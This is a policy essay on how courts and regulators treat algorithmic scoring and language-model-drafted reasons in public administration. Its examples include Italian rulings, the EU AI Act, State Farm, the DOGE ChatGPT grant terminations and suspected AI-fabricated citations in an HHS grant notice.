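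The court welcomed the automation of large numbers of routine decisions, but it treated the algorithm as a general administrative rule, which people had made and a computer merely applied. The rule therefore had to be knowable in every respect, including who wrote it, how they developed it, what priorities it set and which data it used. The administration also had to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that a judge could review whether that rule was reasonable.

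According to AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo*, the later ruling added that a decision with serious effects should not rest on an automated process alone, and called for suitable statistical methods to correct inaccuracies and reduce errors. Chambers' *Administrative Regional Court of Campania, Naples, Sec. III, November 14, 2022* reports that a regional court in Naples has since applied similar reasoning to overpayments. Italy's farm payments agency had used an algorithm to recalculate a subsidy and demanded some of the money back. The court said that using an algorithm could not reduce the protections of ordinary procedure, and that the agency had to give reasons that made its calculation knowable.

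The teachers' algorithm was simple automation, as Fasano notes, and someone could in principle have written out its rule in Italian. A machine-learning system may have no such rule. In *A Transparent Decision-Making in the Digital Age*, Ramotti (2025) distinguishes what people can know from what they can comprehend. In another case, a court in Lazio gave applicants access to a vendor's source code despite the vendor's commercial interests. But Ramotti explains that a machine-learning system consists only partly of code. The rest is numbers set during training, which a person cannot read as reasons.

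An agency with a learned system can partly meet the Italian standard by explaining what the score predicts, which facts raise it most and why the agency thinks those facts are relevant. It should leave out any fact whose relevance it can't defend. An agency can manage this with an explainable model like Amsterdam's, but may not be able to with a large neural network. An Italian court might then reasonably reject the network for decisions that a simpler model could support.

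### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these expectations into statutory duties for "deployers", the organisations that use AI systems. Most of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people, so the housing-benefit score would probably count as high-risk.

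The Act's provision on staff literacy is broader and vaguer. The 2024 text requires every deployer to ensure "to their best extent" that staff know enough about AI for their work with it. The European Commission later proposed that it and national governments should merely encourage this. The Act is firmer on oversight, requiring that people who oversee a high-risk system have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it seems to present a serious risk.

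Before first using a system, a public body must assess how it could affect fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how the system will be used, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, who will oversee the system and what the public body will do if something goes wrong. The public body then reports the results to a regulator. This covers much of what the duty to inquire would require, and at the right time. But the public body assesses itself, and the Act sets no limit on how many people the system may wrongly flag.

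If a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affects someone, the Act also gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If Imane had lost her benefit, Rotterdam would have had to tell her that a score played a part. It is less clear that a decision merely to investigate her would affect her significantly enough to give her this right.

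These rules do not help benefit claimants much yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The right to an explanation depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before then. The 2024 Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line. In the meantime, an agency in the EU must still comply with data protection law and with national rules like those in the Dutch and Italian cases.

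### Who has to know what

Nobody in an agency can know everything that these rules ask for. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal refused to treat an English minister as knowing whatever his officials knew. Officials may filter what reaches him, but they must pass on anything too important to leave out. A sensible way to apply this is to ask what each person decides and what she needs to know to decide it. The system owner in the table is the official who runs the score once the agency has it:

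| Role | What she decides | What she has to know about the housing-benefit score |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Whether to use it, and how many mistakes to accept | It predicts overpayments, not fraud. The low threshold finds 400 and wrongly flags 950 people. What happens to them next |
| Buyer | What to demand from the vendor | Which facts it uses, whose records it learned from, who tested it and how, and what the agency may disclose |
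| System owner | Whether it is still fit to use | Whom past investigators overlooked, the error rates in the north and the south, known failures, and which results mean she must stop |
| Caseworker | What to do about one claim | About seven flags in ten are wrong. Which facts the score cannot see, how to overrule it, and whom to tell |

Somebody has to tell the minister about the 950 people, but she doesn't need to know what kind of model it is. The caseworker must know that a flag is not evidence of fraud, but she doesn't need to know about the training data. All four need to know the intended use, because using a score to stop payments when it was built to choose claims for checking changes the policy.

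Before the system starts, while nobody has a failure to defend, the owner should decide what result would make her suspend it. Suppose investigators check a random sample of 200 claims that the score flags at the low threshold. If the score works as it did in the tests, about 59 of them will be overpaid, and there is less than a one in fifty chance that fewer than 46 will be. The owner could therefore commit to suspending the score if the count falls below 46. She would need separate samples for the north and the south, since a good average can hide a bad result for one of them. She would also need to check some claims the score did not flag to find out how many overpayments it misses.

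This division of knowledge fails if people don't share what they know. Idaho's analyst knew about a gap in the care-budget data, but the department kept using its tool. An agency therefore needs a rule about who tells whom. If three caseworkers notice that the score keeps flagging people who have just left hospital, the owner should hear about it within days, and the buyer should ask the vendor why.

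### When an official could not have known

An official who has found out everything her role requires may still use a system that harms people. We usually blame a person only if she knew, or should have known, what she was doing. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame, because their makers cannot predict what the machines will do.

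An official can be responsible for a model's mistake even if she could not have foreseen it. She knows that fitted models make mistakes, so if she starts using one without any way of noticing them, she is responsible for taking that risk. Amsterdam's officials probably could not have predicted that their corrected model would be biased against Dutch nationals and women. But they ran a pilot that could reveal such a problem and stopped when it did, so it is hard to blame them. If they had introduced the model across the city without further tests, the bias would have been their fault.

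Not knowing about a system's faults excuses some officials but not others. A caseworker whose manager assures her that the agency has tested a score for bias has little reason to doubt it. If the agency never tested it, the manager is to blame. A manager who avoids asking for the error rates because he would then have to act on them is hardly better than one who knows them and does nothing. Even if nobody is to blame for an error, the agency still owes the claimant the money she was wrongly denied, because the agency made the decision and she should not bear the loss.

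### When to refuse

An official can sometimes tell that she should refuse to use a system's output without understanding the model. At the low threshold, a flag is a good enough reason to ask for a payslip. But she knows that about seven in ten of the people flagged were correctly paid, so she should refuse if her manager tells her to stop payments to all of them, because no explanation of how the model works would make that acceptable.

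An official has good reason to set a score aside if the evidence in the file contradicts it, if the claimant is unlike anyone the system was tested on, or if the decision depends on what the score means and nobody can tell her. Unease alone is not enough. If she ignores every score she finds puzzling, claimants will wait longer, and her own hunches may be worse than the score. She should demand more before relying on a score when a mistake would be hard to undo. An unexplained score might be acceptable for deciding whose file to open first, but not for evicting a family.

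A caseworker can usually set aside one output by deciding the claim on the other evidence. She cannot switch off the system, so if she thinks it is failing generally, she should tell the system's owner in writing and say which cases worry her. The owner then has to investigate or suspend it. If the owner does neither and people keep losing money they are entitled to, she has good reason to go to an auditor or ombudsman. But a junior official may risk her job by doing so, and an agency shouldn't depend on her taking that risk. It should keep enough trained staff to decide claims without the system's output, and let any caseworker send them a case without first proving that the system is wrong.

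## Whether officials can give reasons for policies that language models help to write

A language model's draft of a new policy is harder to reject than a fraud score, because the draft includes an argument for the policy. English courts applying the duty to inquire look mainly at what an official found out before she decided. American courts pay more attention to the reasons an agency publishes, which a language model can write in minutes.

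### What American courts expect

In 1981, the federal road safety agency repealed a requirement for new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. It reasoned that carmakers would mostly install belts that people could detach, so the requirement might save few lives. In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary, partly because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

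State Farm still sets the main test for reasoned decision-making under the APA. An agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its choice. It fails the test if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

The explanation must also be the real one. Courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and its lawyers cannot defend the rule with new reasons later. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived.

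A good language model can make a rule's written explanation more complete. But as models write better, a polished explanation becomes weaker evidence that any official thought the problem through. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry 2026), a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, quotes the legal writer Tara Aida's warning that the Administrative Procedure Act may go wrong by treating the written word as "a proxy for intellectual engagement."

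### From computer models to language models

Courts have long allowed agencies to rely on computer models. In Sierra Club v. Costle (1981), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's use of a model to help set pollution limits for new coal-fired power plants. But the court said that the agency had to disclose the model's assumptions and data, and that responsibility for the policy had to stay with the agency "rather than the computer." Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, add that an agency must know a model's limits and defend any part of it that someone challenges.

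Suppose the Transportation Department wants to require better brakes on two million trucks. In its computer model, 0.5 per cent of the trucks crash each year and the brakes would prevent 20 per cent of those crashes, so the rule would prevent 2,000 crashes a year. A haulage company objects that the 20 per cent figure comes from a test track and that the real figure is 10 per cent. The department must then defend its figure or accept that the rule would prevent only 1,000 crashes a year.

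Now suppose an official asks a language model the question and gets the answer "2,000", with the same calculation as the explanation. Jones and Ünel point out in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that staff might not be able to confirm that this explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. The model may have repeated a number from an old report and added the calculation afterwards. The department cannot list the assumptions inside the model, and if it bought the model on ordinary commercial terms, it may not even know what data the developer used for training.

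The official can avoid the problem by not relying on the model's answer. She can find evidence for the crash rate and the effect of the brakes, redo the calculation and publish it. Anyone can then dispute her figures, and it hardly matters how the model produced the idea. Sometimes officials cannot redo the work, for example when a model reads 100,000 comments. The agency is then relying on the model and should have to show how well the model performs.

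### Sorting public comments

Before an agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. At a panel in July 2026, Coglianese recalled that contractors used to photocopy the comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. Software can now do this much faster. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. The Transportation Department uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

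Officials who use a model to sort public comments hand over little judgement if they then read the comments themselves. But a count of supporters and opponents has limited value, because comments are not votes. An agency has a duty to answer significant points, even if only one person raises them. Comments may also not come from people. According to Skerry, Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it.

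Such points are easy to miss. Suppose the truck proposal attracts 10,000 comments, ten of which explain that the new brakes fail in extreme cold, and an official checks the model's summary by reading 200 comments at random. She would probably notice if the model often mistook opposition for support, but she has less than a one in five chance of seeing any of the ten comments about cold. If 9,000 of the comments are copies of form letters, the agency would do better to have software remove the copies and a person read the rest. Reading the other 1,000 would take 50 hours at three minutes each.

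An agency could also deliberately misuse the sorting. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned the same panel that officials could have a model ignore every comment that mentions race. Ascher and Lewis cite an appeals court's statement that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments. They think this could also apply to a model's summaries.

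### Finding rules to repeal

Officials leave more judgement to a model when it suggests which rules an agency should repeal, as SweetREX did for the housing department. The most ambitious plan of this kind came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created in 2025 to cut spending. That summer, the Washington Post obtained a DOGE proposal to use AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026.

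According to Ascher and Lewis, DOGE promised to save 93 per cent of the staff hours. It allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated repeal and a hundredth of a second to review each public comment. At that rate, the reviewer would finish all 10,000 comments on the truck brakes in under two minutes. The large number of repeals expected had not happened when Ascher and Lewis wrote in early 2026.

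Skerry opposes using AI even to suggest subjects for rules. She argues that agencies already know what needs regulating and that the main obstacle is corporate and political opposition. That may be true of new safety rules, but a model could still help find old rules that contradict each other and that nobody has had time to compare. An official would then have to find out why the agency adopted each rule and what would happen without it. That work would take more than 12 minutes, and repeals need proper reasons too, since State Farm was about a repeal.

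### Drafting rules with Gemini

In December 2025, the Transportation Department showed more than 100 employees how its version of Google's Gemini could write regulations. ProPublica revealed the plan the following month, using department records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. One staff member remembered him saying that most of a rule's preamble is just "word salad." The preamble is where an agency explains its reasons, so a court applying State Farm would read that part most closely.

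Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the department aimed to have rules ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a "high school intern" write the rules. The comparison probably underrates current models, but his other worry, that people will get hurt if the department rushes safety rules, does not depend on how good the model is. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. One employee understood the presenter to mean that rule writers would become proofreaders.

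In August 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued a general policy on AI. When staff use AI for a final action document, a "qualified and responsible" employee must now review and validate the results. The department therefore may not publish Gemini's draft unread. But the policy does not explain what it means to validate a legal argument or set a minimum time for the review.

A model's draft can also determine the policy, even if nobody intended it to. Jones and Ünel compare two agencies. One asks a model for three standards, with the pros and cons of each, and picks one. The other gets a single standard and adopts it without further explanation. They think the first agency has the stronger legal position because it has considered alternatives. Asking for several options works only if the official can add a fourth, since a model may steer the choice by offering two weak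 standards beside a third.

### The humanities grants

In April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. In May 2026, a federal court in New York ruled the terminations unlawful. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what can happen when officials let a language model supply their reasons.

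The endowment's staff had rated each grant for its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox of DOGE then took the grants that the staff had found unconnected and gave ChatGPT a short description of each. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no with an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it.

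The words "at all" in the prompt set a very low threshold. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. Because Fox used the prompt only to recheck grants that the staff had cleared, it could add grants to the list but could not remove those the staff had listed by mistake.

By law, the head of the endowment awards its grants after getting advice from a council of experts. Michael McDonald, its acting chairman, did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, but Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused. McDonald had written to them, "It's your decision." DOGE then sent the termination notices with his name typed at the bottom.

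The court held that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It also held that DOGE acted without legal authority, because Congress gave it no power over these grants. None of these holdings forbids agencies from using AI. ChatGPT's answers mattered as evidence of how DOGE chose which grants to end and who actually made the choices. If Fox had written every rationale himself, DOGE would still have had no authority to end the grants.

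McMahon did not decide whether the terminations were also arbitrary under the APA, because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about grants. Her ruling is therefore not a precedent on whether an agency can satisfy State Farm with reasons generated by a language model.

An earlier order in the case, from December 2025, comes closer to that question. The government had at first given the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which mentioned AI. McMahon found that they did not explain how anyone had selected the grants, and ordered the government to produce the rest. It then produced about 3,700 more, including the material on ChatGPT. The government had told the grant holders even less. One version of the notice cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda but did not mention DEI, so the historian of plastics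 could not have replied that her book had nothing to do with DEI.

### The teen pregnancy grants

The second ruling concerned reasons the government had published. In 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services changed the conditions of its grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. According to Georgetown Law, the new policy required grant holders to include abstinence-only education and prohibited "gender ideology" and DEI. Two counties and several health and education groups sued in July.

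On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) granted the plaintiffs' motion in part. It barred the department from implementing the policy, to the extent set out in his opinion, until the court reaches a final decision. In the opinion, Cooper called the changes "likely arbitrary and capricious" and said the department had not given enough evidence for them, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). He also found that the department could not impose criteria that Congress had not intended, according to The Daily Signal's *Obama Judge Blocks Trump Effort to Redirect Teen Pregnancy Funds*.

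The department's grant notices cited seven articles. Two seemed to be made up, and three others did not appear in the journals named. Cooper called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations," which is a suspicion about their origin, but the legal fault would be the same if an employee had invented them. Despite Techdirt's headline, the order does not mention AI, let alone tell the department to stop using it. The order is preliminary, so the department could still win.

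A junior employee with library access could have found these five errors in an afternoon. She would have had more trouble noticing that a model had chosen seven real articles because they supported the policy and left out twenty that did not. Newer models may invent fewer studies, but an agency could still ask them for one-sided evidence.

### Minimum standards, disclosure or a ban

Ascher and Lewis think that the Administrative Procedure Act already requires people to do some of the thinking. An agency that relies on a language model to make a rule should explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it trusts the results. Officials must also deliberate and consider the comments themselves. Ascher and Lewis add that an official may not decide with an "unalterably closed mind," whereas a prompt can make a model unable to question its premises. But a prompt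 can also ask for the best case against a rule, so the law should focus more on whether the official's mind is open. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and direct it at an agency that rubber-stamps a model's work.

Jones and Ünel doubt that a court will ask how an agency used AI if the rule comes with an assessment of the evidence, answers to the main comments and a coherent explanation, unless something else makes the court suspicious. The two rulings are consistent with this. Cooper could fault the published citations without establishing who or what had written them, while McMahon ordered the government to reveal its methods because its first record explained so little. But if Jones and Ünel are right, courts would probably uphold a well-written rule that no official had really considered.

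They therefore want agencies to disclose which model they used, when they used it, what they put into it and how they reviewed the output, and to invite comments on these choices. Ascher suggests in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that the public demand these details in comments on proposed rules. He accepts that the APA may not require disclosure of every use, but thinks an agency must at least give a reasoned reply to the request. In October 2025, the group Student Defense sued the Education Department to find out whether it had used AI to review and answer comments.

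Public Citizen would prefer that agencies not use AI in rulemaking at all. Skerry argues that models make things up, lack expertise and cannot make the moral judgements that rules require, such as how much clean air is worth. Because the government already uses AI in rulemaking, she also proposes safeguards, above all thorough human verification. But she argues that checking a model's work, including what it left out, would probably take longer than having experts do the work themselves.

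Her comparison of AI to a phone's predictive text is out of date, and objections about accuracy weaken as models improve. The moral objection does not weaken, because even a more capable model has no mandate to decide what clean air is worth. But that objection applies to letting a model make the decision, and it has little force against asking one to find every study of a pollutant.

Her point about checking is true of some tasks but not others. Confirming that a study exists takes minutes, while finding it might have taken days. Confirming that a model has missed nothing could mean repeating the whole search. An agency could test for omissions by giving a model the comments on a completed rule and seeing whether it finds the objections that turned out to matter. The rule would have to be recent, since the model might have learned the answers to an older one in training.

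Several researchers who spoke to ProPublica thought that AI could save time as a research assistant if agencies supervised it closely and were open about using it. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, said it made sense to try these tools, but "with a lot of skepticism." This middle position is the easiest to defend, provided that agencies do more than proofread what the AI writes.

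### What belongs in the record

When someone challenges a rule in court, the judges review the agency's record of the decision, which is supposed to contain everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. But courts usually leave out internal drafts and discussions so that officials can speak freely. A prompt could belong in the record or be left out as internal discussion. "Make this paragraph shorter" is like a note to a colleague, but Fox's question about DEI was the test for putting grants on the list.

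A sensible rule would require the record to include a model's output and prompt whenever the agency relied on work that no official redid. If a model sorted the comments, the record should contain the categories, the prompt and the error rate on a sample that people read. If an official replaced the model's crash estimate with her own calculation, the record needs only her calculation. The record should also include any prompt that fixed the conclusion in advance, such as "write a justification for repealing this rule," because it may show that the published reasons were contrived.

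The Transportation Department's policy makes it difficult for officials to give reasons for rules that language models help to write, because the department's AI tools delete prompts and outputs after seven days. Before then, employees must recognise anything that counts as an official record and move it into a proper filing system. The public often has a month or two to comment on a proposal, and a lawsuit can come much later. An employee who did not think that a prompt mattered in March can't produce it for a judge in November. It would be safer to keep everything connected with a rule until the time for challenging it has passed.

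### Whether an official can make a draft's reasons her own

Agency heads have always signed rules that other people wrote. A lawyer drafts the preamble to a secretary of transportation's rule on truck brakes, but nobody thinks the reasons in it are the lawyer's rather than hers. If she can adopt a lawyer's reasons, it is hard to see why she could never adopt a model's, since the source of an argument doesn't determine whether it is sound or whether she acted on it.

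An official's published reasons are her own only if they affected her decision. Suppose Gemini's draft justifies the brakes by predicting 2,000 fewer crashes a year. One official confirms that the cited studies exist, corrects the grammar and signs. He would have signed even if the estimate had been 50 crashes, so the reasons are not his own. Another discovers that the 20 per cent figure came from a test track, halves the estimate and checks whether the benefits still exceed the costs. She also compares the rule with better driver training and, because of the ten comments, adds an exception for very cold places. She would have dropped the rule if the estimate had come out at 50 crashes, so the reasons she publishes are her own, even if Gemini wrote most of the sentences.

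McDonald is an extreme example of the same failure. He testified that he had made the final decisions, but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. McMahon treated this as evidence that McDonald had not really made the decisions.

One objection is that the second official is less independent than she seems. She took the problem, the main solution and the terms of the argument from the draft, and might have thought of something different without it. Staff drafts have the same effect, but she can ask a colleague which options he rejected and why. If she asks the model, its answer may be made up. She can reduce the draft's influence by writing down, before asking for the draft, the goal, the obvious alternatives and the evidence that would change her mind.

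The official may also adopt a value judgement in the draft without noticing it. If the draft counts the cost of brakes to haulage companies but not the pain of people who survive crashes, she could check every number and still approve a choice she never considered. Crash survivors can point this out if the agency publishes the rule for comment, but that helps only if somebody there reads their comments.

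Courts will rarely be able to tell the two officials apart. Since United States v. Morgan (1941), they have generally refused to question officials about how they reached a decision, and the depositions in the humanities case were unusual. The agency can find out more easily. Before an official signs, a colleague could ask her to defend the rule without looking at the draft and to say what would have made her reject it. The second official could answer easily, but the first would need to go back and do the work, which he could not do properly if the department held him to a 20-minute draft and a 30-day deadline.
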